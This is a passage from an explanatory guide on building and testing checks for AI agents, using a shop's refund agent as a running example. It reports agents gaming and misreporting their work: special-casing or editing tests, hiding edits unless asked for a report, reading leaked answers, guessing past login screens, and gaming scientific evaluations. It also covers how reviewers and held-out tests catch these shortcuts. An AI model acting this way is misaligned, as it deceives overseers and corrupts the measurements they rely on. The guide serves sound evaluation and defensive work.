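Every shortcut was a special case in the code, and a special case can't satisfy two contradictory tests. The rise from GPT-5's 2.9% to Sonnet's 43% doesn't show that models have become worse, because the test conditions differed. GPT-5 had no tools and up to ten submissions, while Ghosh's agents had tools and three submissions.

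Developers also publish shortcut rates from their own impossible tasks. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, Claude Mythos Preview took shortcuts on 37.5% of impossible coding problems and Claude Opus 4.6 on 45%. Rates vary so much with the model, tasks and instructions that a team can't assume a published rate applies to its own agent.

### When training or tuning rewards the shortcut

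In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that in about 0.06% of training episodes on a large family of coding tasks, the model was rewarded for obtaining answers or hidden tests from outside the task. The rate for earlier models was 0.12% to 0.44%. Attempts were far more common, and on the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with recent models, a judge flagged them in roughly 20% to 28% of each model's episodes.

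Some computer-use training tasks opened on a login screen but gave the agent no password, so training rewarded guessing one. On new tasks with a login screen, Mythos 5.1 and all the other Claude models tested tried to get past it in every run. On other unfamiliar computer tasks, Mythos 5.1 took shortcuts about 15% of the time. Anthropic then audited all the computer-use environments in its training mix, found that about half rewarded shortcuts or made them possible, and removed those environments from future training runs.

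Anthropic had tried to find such gaps before training but missed them, partly because it had tested the environments with older models that couldn't find the shortcuts. A team that switches its agent to a stronger model should therefore recheck its old tests for gaps.

The login result can't show how much of the behavior came from this training, since the earlier models showed it too. A comparison before and after training is better evidence. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%.

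Selection can have a similar effect without any training. In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a search program had a coding agent write many versions of a C compiler and kept the one that scored best on the visible tests. An early version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of a set hidden from the agent. The search replaced it with a program that just stored the expected outputs and passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones.

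A developer who tunes a prompt makes the same kind of selection. Suppose the shop tries 20 versions of its prompt on 40 tasks, and every version would handle 80% of requests correctly. If the results are independent, the best version will score about 91% on average, through luck alone. On new tasks, it would score about 80%.

Tuning can also push an agent too far in one direction. Anthropic warns that if tests check only whether an agent searches the web when it should, the agent may end up searching for almost everything. If most of the shop's tests were like case B, in which a refusal is correct, the developer could raise the score by making the agent refuse more often.

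### When the model has seen the answers

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many flawed tests and also found that models had been trained on some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a particular parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled roughly which release of the software had introduced that parameter.

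OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three models could reproduce the published fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. GPT-5 could see the solutions while it asked, so a judge checked that it hadn't given too much away. The results are convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but they don't show how many passes came from memory.

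Private tests reduce this danger, but answers can also leak through the test environment. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the saved record of code changes) from earlier runs. This is another reason to start each run from a clean copy.

### Tests the agent can't see or edit

Hiding the tests from agents almost eliminated successful shortcuts in ImpossibleBench, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. With read-only tests, agents did about as well on those tasks as they did with full access. They could no longer edit the tests, but they could still write code that special-cased them.

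Another option is to show the agent one set of tests and hold back a second. Let *v* be the share of visible tests that a program passes and *h* the share of held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues measure the gap:

Δ = *v* − *h*

The 30 tasks range from a small file reader to an operating system. The visible tests mostly check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features that the specification already requires. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so only the held-out tests showed which programs worked. The gap between the visible and held-out pass rates grew with the size of the program. Among the runs with the largest gaps, it rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution.

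This protection required an average of 93 held-out tests per task, and the experiments cost nearly $39,000 in model fees. Showing the agent more tests instead did not reliably narrow the gap. When the visible tests also combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

A gap doesn't prove that the agent took a shortcut, since a genuine attempt can also fail on new inputs. *Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore counts only confirmed shortcuts and divides them by the number of solutions that pass the visible tests. If 50 of 100 solutions pass and 10 of those used a shortcut, the rate is 20%. Dividing by all 100 would give a weak model a low rate merely because few of its solutions pass.

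The shop could tune its prompt on 40 tasks and keep another 20 for a final check before release. If the developer edits the prompt to fix failures on the 20, those tasks become part of the tuning set, and the shop needs new ones for the final check.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) combined several of these protections in *Automating ML for Science*. In a pilot, they gave an agent the original code and data for 12 scientific tasks and asked it to improve the published results. The agent gamed the evaluation on five tasks, for example by reporting only favourable results or using the test data to choose its model. For the main study, the researchers kept the test data out of reach, ran the final evaluation in a separate container and had another agent audit each run. The auditing agents had caught every known case of gaming in the pilot, and they flagged none in the main study.

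The tasks also changed between the two studies, so the improvement can't be credited to any one protection. The preparation took considerable human work, because the researchers reproduced every published result, wrote missing training programs for three benchmarks, and had two people recheck each task.

### Permission to report an impossible task

Clear instructions take little effort to write and can sharply reduce shortcuts. On ImpossibleBench's conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 took shortcuts in 92% of runs with a loosely worded prompt, but in only 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. With the same instruction, o3 still took shortcuts in 33% of runs. The instruction also helped less on the longer SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell only from 66% to 54%.

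Zhong and colleagues got better results there by letting agents end a run and ask for human help when they found an error in the task. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss on solvable tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

Ghosh tested single sentences added to Claude Sonnet 5.5's prompt on the same 60 one-off tasks:

| Sentence added | Tasks passed by a shortcut |
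|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 1 |

The last sentence mentions no observer, so avoiding detection can't fully explain the results. Ghosh also gave some agents an extra tool and falsely told them that nobody recorded its use. The agents did not shift their shortcuts to that tool. Sonnet's scores on the original tasks barely changed with any of the sentences, but the study had only 30 such tasks and could have missed a small loss.

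Telling an agent not to take shortcuts doesn't always help. On the impossible computer-use tasks described in *Reward Hacking*, a prompt against shortcuts cut Mythos Preview's rate of taking them from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24% to 31.6%. A team should test the wording on its own agent, and include solvable tasks to see whether the agent now gives up too easily. The refund agent should also be able to pass a case to a member of staff when an item comes back broken and the policy doesn't cover damage.

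### Reviewers and false accusations

A judge that reads traces can catch shortcuts that the tests miss. In ImpossibleBench, judges caught 86% to 89% of the shortcuts on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one case, the agent wrote code that contradicted its task and gave "backward compatibility" as the reason, which the judge accepted.

Ghosh's judge caught all 55 shortcuts, while fixed rules applied to the run records caught 27. But the shortcuts were plain special cases in short programs, so the judge would probably do worse on larger programs. The records also showed that Sonnet changed a test and then restored it in three runs, which the final files didn't show. The records should therefore be stored where the agent can't alter them.

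Asking the agent to explain its changes also exposed the shortcut. When Ghosh's agents had to write a final report on what they had changed and why, they disclosed the special case in all 55 reports. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus hadn't mentioned it in any of their 52 shortcut runs. The request is easy to add to any coding agent, although an agent trained to please the report's reader might disclose less.

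Reviewers also flag honest agents. Ghosh's judge flagged 5 of 202 passes on the original tasks, or about 2.5%. In three of those, the agent had fitted its code to a test that was wrong by accident. In the other two, the agent had tried to install software. Suppose the judge reviews 1,000 passes, 10 of which used a shortcut. Even if it catches all 10, at a 2.5% false-alarm rate it would also flag about 25 honest runs, so roughly 70% of the runs it flagged would be honest.

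Labels based only on actions can also be unfair. In a pilot with a small model, Ghosh's rules counted nine runs as false claims of success because the agent had edited a contradictory test, but the agent had disclosed the edit in all nine. Someone should read a flagged run before discarding the result or blaming the model.

### Gaming or a bad specification?

Some of these cases support a less alarming explanation, that most wrong verdicts come from mistakes in the task or its tests. The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro found flaws in at least 15% of tasks, while Anthropic measured rewarded cheating in well under 1% of its coding episodes. One figure counts tasks and the other counts episodes, but the gap between them is large.

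When a task's instructions don't match its grading, the check can reward agents for ignoring the instructions. Anthropic describes tasks by the evaluation group METR that told agents to reach a certain score, while the grading required them to exceed it. Claude lost marks for following the instructions, and models that ignored the stated goal did better.

Zhao and colleagues' review of their own results also supports this view. Deliberate exploits like the fake compiler were rare. More often, the agent had built features that worked separately but not together, and the visible tests didn't catch this ordinary bad engineering. Zhong, Li and colleagues add that an agent can game a check without bad intent, because scientific code often lacks a clear metric or a fixed set of test data.

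Even GPT-5's drop from 92% to 1% can be read this way. The loosest prompt told the agent to follow the specification and pass every test, which was impossible, so it had to break one of the two instructions. But this reading doesn't explain why GPT-5 still took shortcuts on 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks when the prompt specified which instruction had priority, or why some agents edited tests they had been told to leave alone.

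Specification errors probably cause more wrong verdicts than gaming does today, at least on coding benchmarks, but gaming is a separate problem. An unfair test stays about as unfair until somebody fixes it, whereas gaming becomes more common each time training or tuning rewards a shortcut.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by running the same agent on the same tasks, both with the tests visible and with them hidden. If the agent writes the same faulty code either way, the fault is an ordinary mistake that the tests are too weak to catch. If the faulty code appears only when the agent can see the tests, and fits only those tests, the agent is gaming them. The researchers would first have to confirm that each task and its tests agree. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a program that looks for conflicts between coding tasks and their tests.

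They would then repeat the comparison after each round of training or tuning, using tests held out from that process. A gap between visible and held-out scores that was there from the start and stays the same points to a flawed test. If the gap widens with each round, the visible scores are becoming a less reliable measure of whether the agent does the task. The tasks should come from ordinary work, because impossible tasks show what an agent does when it can't succeed honestly, but not how often it ends up in that position.

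## Testing the checks themselves

A check is a program, so developers can test it before they rely on it. They run it on a few inputs whose correct verdict they already know. Five trials expose many of the faults described so far:

| Trial input | Right verdict | Likely fault if the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | Pass | The check is broken or the task is impossible |
| An agent that does nothing | Fail | The check doesn't require any work |
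| A damaged or truncated solution | Fail | The check misses a requirement |
| A correct solution in a different form | Pass | The check fits only one solution |
| The same input twice | The same verdict twice | Chance affects the verdict |

The trials take little work, because the developer can write the runs by hand or edit a recorded one. Anthropic recommends a reference solution for every task, because a solution that passes shows that the task is possible and that the check can accept a successful run. It doesn't show that the check can reject a failed run, since a check that passes everything would also pass the reference solution.

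### The trials on case B

In case B, the agent should refuse the refund and say that the item must come back first. Suppose the developer's first check looks only at the refund records:

```python
TRIALS = {
    # name: (closing message, right verdict)
    "reference": (
        "We can refund order 311 once the item is back with us.", True),
    "does nothing": ("", False),
    "damaged": ("I'm sorry, we can't refund order 311.", False),
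    "other form": (
        "Please return the item, and then we'll send your $80.", True),
}

def records_only(refunds, message):
    return refunds == []

def wrong_verdicts(check):
    wrong = []
    for name, (message, expected) in TRIALS.items():
        # check each run three times, in case the verdict changes
        verdicts = {check([], message) for _ in range(3)}
        if verdicts != {expected}:
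            wrong.append(name)
    return wrong
```

The damaged run is the reference run with the reason cut from its message. For `records_only`, the function returns `["does nothing", "damaged"]`. Neither run paid out any money, so the records are correct, but the customer got no answer in the "does nothing" run and no reason in the damaged run.

The quickest repair is to search the message for a word from the reference solution, such as "back". That catches both bad runs but rejects the good message that says "return" instead. A better repair keeps the condition on the records and adds the judge's criterion from the fourth view:

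```python
def with_judge(refunds, message):
    return refunds == [] and reason_given(message) == 1
```

| Trial | Records only | Records and "back" | Records and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Does nothing | **False pass** | Fail | Fail |
| Damaged | **False pass** | Fail | Fail |
| Other form | Pass | **False fail** | Pass |
| Repeated | Same | Same | Depends on the judge |

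The last column assumes that the judge applies its criterion correctly, so the developer still has to run the trials. Three repeats will usually expose a judge whose verdict often changes. But if the judge is wrong one time in 20, three repeats will include a wrong verdict only about 14% of the time.

A developer can also damage the reference run by deleting its `get_order` call. The agent then gives the right reason without looking up the order, and the repaired check passes the run. The shop probably shouldn't accept this, because the same guess would be wrong for order 310, so the check should also require the lookup.

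### Scoring 38% by doing nothing

The first check for case B has the same gap as tau-bench, a well-known benchmark. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that did nothing. It scored 38% on tau-bench's airline tasks, where an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, had scored 35%. The agent that did nothing scored 6% on the retail tasks.

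In one of those airline tasks, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable. The task required no particular text in the reply, so an agent that did nothing could pass because the database stayed unchanged. Repeating the runs doesn't expose this flaw, because such an agent passes the same tasks every time.

Tau-bench's developers wrote reference solutions and checked the tasks by hand, but they reported no results for a trivial agent. Zhu and colleagues found the same omission in eight of the other nine benchmarks they examined.

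The same paper introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is built around two conditions:

- Task validity: an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability that the task is meant to measure.
- Outcome validity: the check returns a pass if and only if the agent has succeeded.

Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity. According to the list, the reference for an end-state check should include every state that a successful agent could reach. The check should also cover things that should not have changed, and a trivial change should not be enough to pass it.

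Zhu and colleagues used the list to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites. In one kind of attack, the agent gets the database to run a `SLEEP` command, which makes it pause. The check only looked for that command in the database log, so an agent could pass by putting it in a part of a query that never ran. This flaw inflated the results by 32.5 percentage points.

Tau-bench has changed since then. Sierra's page for *tau2 bench* lists more than 75 task fixes, which removed incorrect expected actions, clarified instructions and corrected impossible constraints. Princeton also offers a 26-task version of the original airline set that leaves out the flawed tasks.

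These changes corrected many tasks, but *Veritas*, published in November 2026, reports that an agent that does nothing still gets full marks on 23 of tau2-bench's airline tasks, for the same reason.

### Gates for a whole benchmark

*Veritas* turns trials like these into five gates:

1. The check accepts the reference solution.
2. It accepts some trial runs and rejects others.
3. If someone deletes one condition from the check, at least one trial run exposes the deletion.
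4. A person examines every unexpected verdict and decides whether the check or the trial run is at fault.
5. Three repeats give the same verdicts.

The third gate resembles the mutation score for ordinary code, and applying it reveals a gap in the shop's trials. None of the four runs contains a refund, so the developer could delete `refunds == []` from the repaired check and still get the right verdict on all of them. The trials need another damaged run, in which the agent explains the rule but pays the $80 anyway.

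A program can produce many of the trial runs. For tau2-bench, the researchers created near misses by removing one step from the reference solution or changing one argument to a neighbouring value. They also added a harmless lookup to create a correct solution in a different form. For SWE-bench Verified, they removed one of the lines that the human developer's patch added. For Terminal-Bench, they cut the reference script short or corrupted a file it had produced, for example by multiplying a number by 1.1.

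They ran all five gates on tau2-bench and SWE-bench Verified, but only the first, second and fourth on Terminal-Bench. The official checks accepted these wrong solutions:

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline and banking | 146 | Near misses on 33 tasks, doing nothing on 23 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 140 | None on 138 tasks; verdicts changed between repeats on 2 |
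| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 10 damaged solutions, on 6 tasks |

On the 33 tau2-bench tasks, the check caught only 53% of the near misses on average. The Terminal-Bench row leaves out another 33 tasks because the reference solution didn't pass or the task wouldn't run in the researchers' setup.

SWE-bench Verified's nearly perfect result is misleading. OpenAI's audit had found many tests there that reject correct fixes, but these trials couldn't reveal that fault because the only correct patch they included for each task was the human developer's. For example, the test that imports `get_annotation` would pass these trials because it accepts the developer's patch, which contains that function, and rejects an empty one. Deleting one line also won't reproduce the subtler mistakes that agents make, such as failing to convert a password to text.

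The Terminal-Bench result shows why the fourth gate needs a person. The tests accepted 44 of 133 damaged solutions, but inspection showed that 34 of the 44 still met every requirement, in some cases because the damage had removed only a line that printed a message. A team that counted all 44 as false passes would have changed tests that were working.

The repeat trial is most useful for judges. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, uses one model to judge all its tasks. On 72 of 500 tasks, the judge changed its verdict when given the same input twice at temperature zero. On 47 tasks, it rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer. Its instructions allow numbers to be off by 5%, but on 100 tasks it failed answers that were 4% off, and on 40 it passed answers that were 6% off, so a rule this precise should be checked in code.

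### When an agent writes the check

*Veritas* is mainly about generating checks. A coding agent receives a task and its starting state, without a reference solution or any run to grade, and writes a check. The system adds three things to an ordinary coding agent:

- A list of the evidence the check will receive, with a rule that the end state outweighs the conversation wherever both bear on a requirement.
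- A searchable library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline service, for requirements that the task leaves unstated.
- Nine principles for writing the check. One says to use the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong, and another says that a run which does nothing must fail.

The system then tries out the check. If the check crashes or accepts a run known to be wrong, the agent gets one chance to rewrite it.

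In one example, a banking customer gives a date of birth when asked, but the agent never makes the call that records the identity verification. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, wrote a check that passed this run because the date of birth appeared in the conversation. The check from *Veritas* looked for the database record and failed the run because the record was missing.

The researchers compared the generated checks with the official ones using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

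*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of verdicts that match and *p*ₑ is the share that would match by chance. The shop's judge agreed with people on 85 of 100 refusal messages. Half would have matched by chance, so its kappa is 0.35 ÷ 0.50, or 0.70. With the same model throughout, the researchers' system scored 0.79 on tau2-bench, 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, while the best of seven ordinary coding agents scored 0.73, 0.69 and 0.39. The researchers counted a missing verdict as wrong.

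The new system's lead is modest. On tau2-bench, the score of the runner-up, Claude Code, varied by 0.08 between two identical runs, which is more than the new system's lead. With GPT-5.6 as the model, OpenAI's own coding agent wrote better checks than the new system on all three benchmarks where the researchers could compare them.

On Terminal-Bench, the generated checks erred mostly by rejecting correct work. They rejected 97% of the runs that did nothing but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The automatic tryout can't catch this error because the system has no correct solution to try. A team that lets an agent write its checks should therefore test them on the reference solution first, then on several successful runs that differ in form.

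### Change the instruction or relax the test

Once a trial shows that a check rejects good work, the developer has to decide what to repair. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had gone through human review, automated audits and deliberate attempts to cheat its tests before its release. Within months, users had more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, describe the revision that followed, which changed 28 of the 89 tasks:

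- In 16 tasks, the instruction and the test disagreed.
- Another fault, in 12 tasks, came from software packages or websites that had changed since the release.
- In 8 tasks, the environment was at fault, usually because it allowed too little time, memory or computing power.

Some tasks had more than one fault.

According to the Terminal-Bench release note (2026), the biggest gain was 12.1 percentage points, for Claude Code with Opus 4.6. Much of the overall change came from five tasks whose pass rates rose from 15% or less to more than 50%, because the old tests had been rejecting valid solutions. Some pass rates fell. On one task, a broken setup had left the test with no correct answer to compare against, so it had passed wrong work. After the repair, that task's pass rate dropped from 53% to 37%.

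When a task's instruction doesn't match its test, developers can change either one. The AI company Z.ai had earlier published corrections to 11 tasks that added the tests' requirements to the instructions. Buchanan and colleagues more often relaxed the test. They argue that stating the test's requirements gives the agent part of the solution, while a looser test keeps the task as hard as its designer intended. They still changed some instructions, including one for a task whose test required the agent to leave a database file unchanged. The revised instruction now includes that restriction.

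A test for case B that requires the word "label" would present the same choice. If the shop wants its agent to offer return labels, it should put that in the policy, which the agent also reads when it serves real customers. Otherwise, the developer should remove that requirement from the test.

Relaxing a test can also make it accept bad work. Buchanan and colleagues rerun the reference solution on each proposed repair, but that solution will nearly always pass a looser test. The developer should also rerun the damaged solutions to check that the test still rejects them. Rerunning the reference solution is more useful for catching tasks that break because something outside them has changed.

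### Good work that the trials leave out

*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) shows how a check can do well in such trials and still be unfair. At Meta, an agent built coding tasks from changes that developers had already merged, and a judge compared each new patch with the merged one. On 142 of these tasks, the judge passed every merged patch and failed every patch that added only a comment, belonged to another task or consisted of padding. It passed 8% to 28% of patches that contained only half of the changed files.

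Three engineering experts then reviewed 30 randomly chosen tasks and 58 of the judge's verdicts on real runs. They considered 40 verdicts correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the judge wrongly failed the agent for omitting details, such as the permitted values of a setting, that were in the merged patch but not in the task description.

The trials couldn't expose this fault because the merged patch always contains the missing details. Exposing it would take a patch that follows the description but fills in those details differently. The sample is small, and only one expert rated each task. The experts also saw the judge's reasoning, which may have persuaded them, so the judge could be wrong more often than 5 times in 58.

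Shahidi and colleagues also required that stronger models score higher than weaker ones. This requirement needs no labelled runs, but it isn't very demanding. A judge that read only the agent's account of its work, and never the code, still ranked the models as expected. The judge failed a different requirement because it accepted at least 90% of every model's patches.

### When the reference solution is wrong too

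Trial inputs can't expose a requirement that both the check and the reference solution miss. Suppose the developer forgets the identity rule in case A. The reference solution looks up order 310, pays $80 and confirms it to the customer, and the check looks for the payment and the confirmation. Every trial comes out right:

| Trial | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Reference: looks up the order, pays $80, confirms | Pass |
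| Does nothing | Fail |
| Damaged: pays $8 | Fail |
| Other form: reads the policy first, then pays $80 and confirms | Pass |
| Any of these, repeated | Same |

The check would still pass an agent that never verifies anybody. Deleting conditions one at a time doesn't reveal this gap, because the check never had a condition requiring verification. *Veritas* therefore treats its gates as necessary but not sufficient.

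A reference solution can also break the rules. Princeton's list of problems in tau-bench's airline tasks includes reference solutions that cancel flights the policy forbids cancelling. An agent that follows the policy fails these tasks, even though the reference solution passes its own check.

Automated reviewers miss some of these errors as well. Buchanan and colleagues tried their audit on 34 tasks from other benchmarks. It flagged 14, and people confirmed that 12 were faulty. Among the tasks it hadn't flagged, people found a wrong reference answer, a check that gave inconsistent verdicts, and a question with two plausible answers.

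Somebody therefore has to read traces. Anthropic's engineers do this regularly, because a trace shows whether the agent made a real mistake or the check rejected a valid solution. They also treat a task as probably broken if it fails in every one of many runs. The shop needs to read passing traces as well as failing ones, since an agent that skips `verify_identity` in case A would pass. A reader who knows the policy would notice the missing call even though no check tests for it.

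The reader can be wrong too, so the shop still needs Anthropic's two-expert standard. It could have two staff members judge the trial runs and a sample of real traces against the written policy, without seeing the check's verdicts or each other's. If they agree with each other but not with the check, the check is probably wrong. If they disagree, the shop probably has to clarify its policy before fixing the check.

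## How many runs a verdict needs, and when to run the checks

The refund agent can handle case A correctly in one run and skip the identity check in the next, with the same prompt, model and order. An accurate check passes the first run and fails the second, but neither result is enough to decide whether to release the agent. Huo and colleagues compare agent tests to "flaky" tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on unchanged code. Programmers usually try to fix a flaky test, but much of the variation in agent tests comes from the agent itself. The shop therefore needs to measure how often the agent passes and base the release decision on that rate.

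### How much results vary

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a total of 60,000 runs. Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten benchmark scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

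In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical until one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole folder and fixed the bug.

Results on a single task can vary much more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in business software, reports that one model's scores ranged from 0 to 0.679 across three runs of the same task, although every run started from the same state.

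Between early 2024 and mid-2026, new models became substantially more accurate, but their consistency and other measures of reliability improved only a little. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by running 15 models released in that period five times on each task.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose a developer runs one task *n* times and the agent succeeds in *c* of them. Two measures describe what would happen in *k* attempts. pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do:

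pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. If the agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs, there are 120 ways to choose three of them. Only one choice contains all three failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. In 35 choices, all three runs are successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%. Cubing the 70% success rate gives 34%, and this method overestimates pass^3 on average. For a set of tasks, the developer calculates each measure per task and averages the results.

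Anthropic recommends pass@k for products where one success is enough and pass^k where users expect consistent behaviour. A coding agent can make five attempts at a fix if good tests can pick out one that works. An agent handling a customer's refund request gets only one attempt, so the shop should use pass^k.

As *k* grows, pass^k falls towards zero on any task that the agent sometimes fails. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on a task has a pass^3 of 42% and a pass^10 of about 6%. The shop should therefore always report *k* with the score.

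The two measures also help explain an average. Both of these agents succeed in 75% of single attempts:

| Agent | Success rate by task | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 75% on every task | 98% | 42% |
| Consistent | 100% on three quarters of tasks, 0% on the rest | 75% | 75% |

The erratic agent can do every task, but not reliably. The consistent agent always fails the same tasks, so the developer should look for a missing ability or a broken test. Real agents fall in between. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five.

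### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Even the strongest current models are less consistent than their single-try scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. They form 136 families, each with four versions of the same problem. The researchers ran every question six times and estimated how often a model would answer all four versions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

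| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 grew from 6.6 points to 29.4. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

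These figures don't predict how often an agent will fail at work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and the models answered in a single turn without tools. A refund takes several steps, and an error in any of them can spoil it. The result does show that models with similar single-try scores can differ widely in consistency.

### Rules for a release

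The simplest release rule, and the usual one for ordinary unit tests, is that every test must pass. Suppose the shop has 50 tasks and a sound version of the agent passes each of them 98% of the time. The chance that it passes all 50 in one attempt is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so the rule blocks a sound version 64% of the time. Developers would soon learn to rerun the tests until they passed, and the rule would no longer protect against bad releases.

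Allowing a few failures helps, but it also lets worse versions through. Here is how three rules treat a sound version and one that passes each task only 90% of the time, assuming that the runs are independent:

| Rule | Blocks the 98% version | Releases the 90% version |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 runs pass | **64%** | 0.5% |
| At most 3 of 50 runs fail | 2% | **25%** |
| At most 7 of 150 runs fail (three per task) | 1% | 1% |

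The last rule makes few mistakes of either kind, but it needs three times as many runs. It can also miss a task that fails every time. If case B failed all three of its runs and everything else passed, the total would be only three failures, and the shop would release an agent that pays for items it hasn't received. The shop should also block a release if any task fails every run.

Some failures are too serious to include in an average. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time can still do catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. A single run in which the agent pays a stranger shows that it can happen, so the shop should investigate it however many other runs pass.

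A clean record is much weaker evidence. If the agent paid a stranger in 10% of runs, it would get through 30 runs without doing so about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). After 30 clean runs, the shop can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 10%. The upper limit after *n* clean runs is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so ruling out a rate of one in 100 takes about 300 clean runs, and one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. For rare and costly mistakes, enforcing the rule in the refund tool is more practical than relying on repeated tests.

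Comparing two versions takes more runs than many developers expect. Let *p*₁ be the old version's pass rate and *p*₂ the new one's. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each version needs about this many independent runs:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For a drop from 90% to 80%, this gives 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 200 runs per version. A drop to 70% takes about 60, while a drop to 85% takes about 680. This fits Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 tasks, since early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. Later improvements are smaller and harder to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified typically takes nine passes through the whole benchmark, or 4,500 runs, for each agent.

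How reliable an agent must be depends on whether a person reviews its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. The shop could start by having staff approve each refund, then remove that step once the agent has met a stricter standard.

### Repeating a task or adding a new one

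The shop could get its 200 runs by running 20 tasks ten times each. This gives a good estimate of how the agent handles those 20 tasks, but a weaker one of how it will handle new customers. If the agent always fails when an order contains two identical items, and none of the 20 tasks includes such an order, more repeats won't reveal the problem.

Statisticians describe this loss with an effective sample size. For *t* tasks with *m* runs each:

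effective runs = *tm* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* measures how strongly the results of runs on the same task resemble each other. It is 0 if the task makes no difference to the result and 1 if every run of a task ends the same way. With 20 tasks and ten runs each, the 200 runs are equivalent to 200 independent runs if *ρ* is 0, about 36 if it is 0.5, and only 20 if it is 1. To learn about new customers, the shop should add tasks before it adds repeats. Repeats are more useful for checking whether a change has made the agent worse on existing tasks.

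Varying an existing task is an easy way to create new ones. Kelly and colleagues found that when a model failed one version of a question, it was only slightly more likely to fail the others. When one of the 12 best models failed any of a question's four versions, it usually failed only one. The shop could therefore run case A with different prices, order numbers and wordings instead of repeating one version. Varying the wording is especially important, because Rabanser and colleagues found that many models handled faulty tools well but did worse when someone rephrased the request.

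Runs can also fail together because of the test environment. In Anthropic's example, several runs fail because the machine has too little memory. They look like separate failures but share one cause outside the agent. Each run therefore needs enough computing power as well as a clean copy of the shop's records. If many unrelated tasks fail at the same time, the developer should suspect the environment first.

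### Stopping once the evidence is clear

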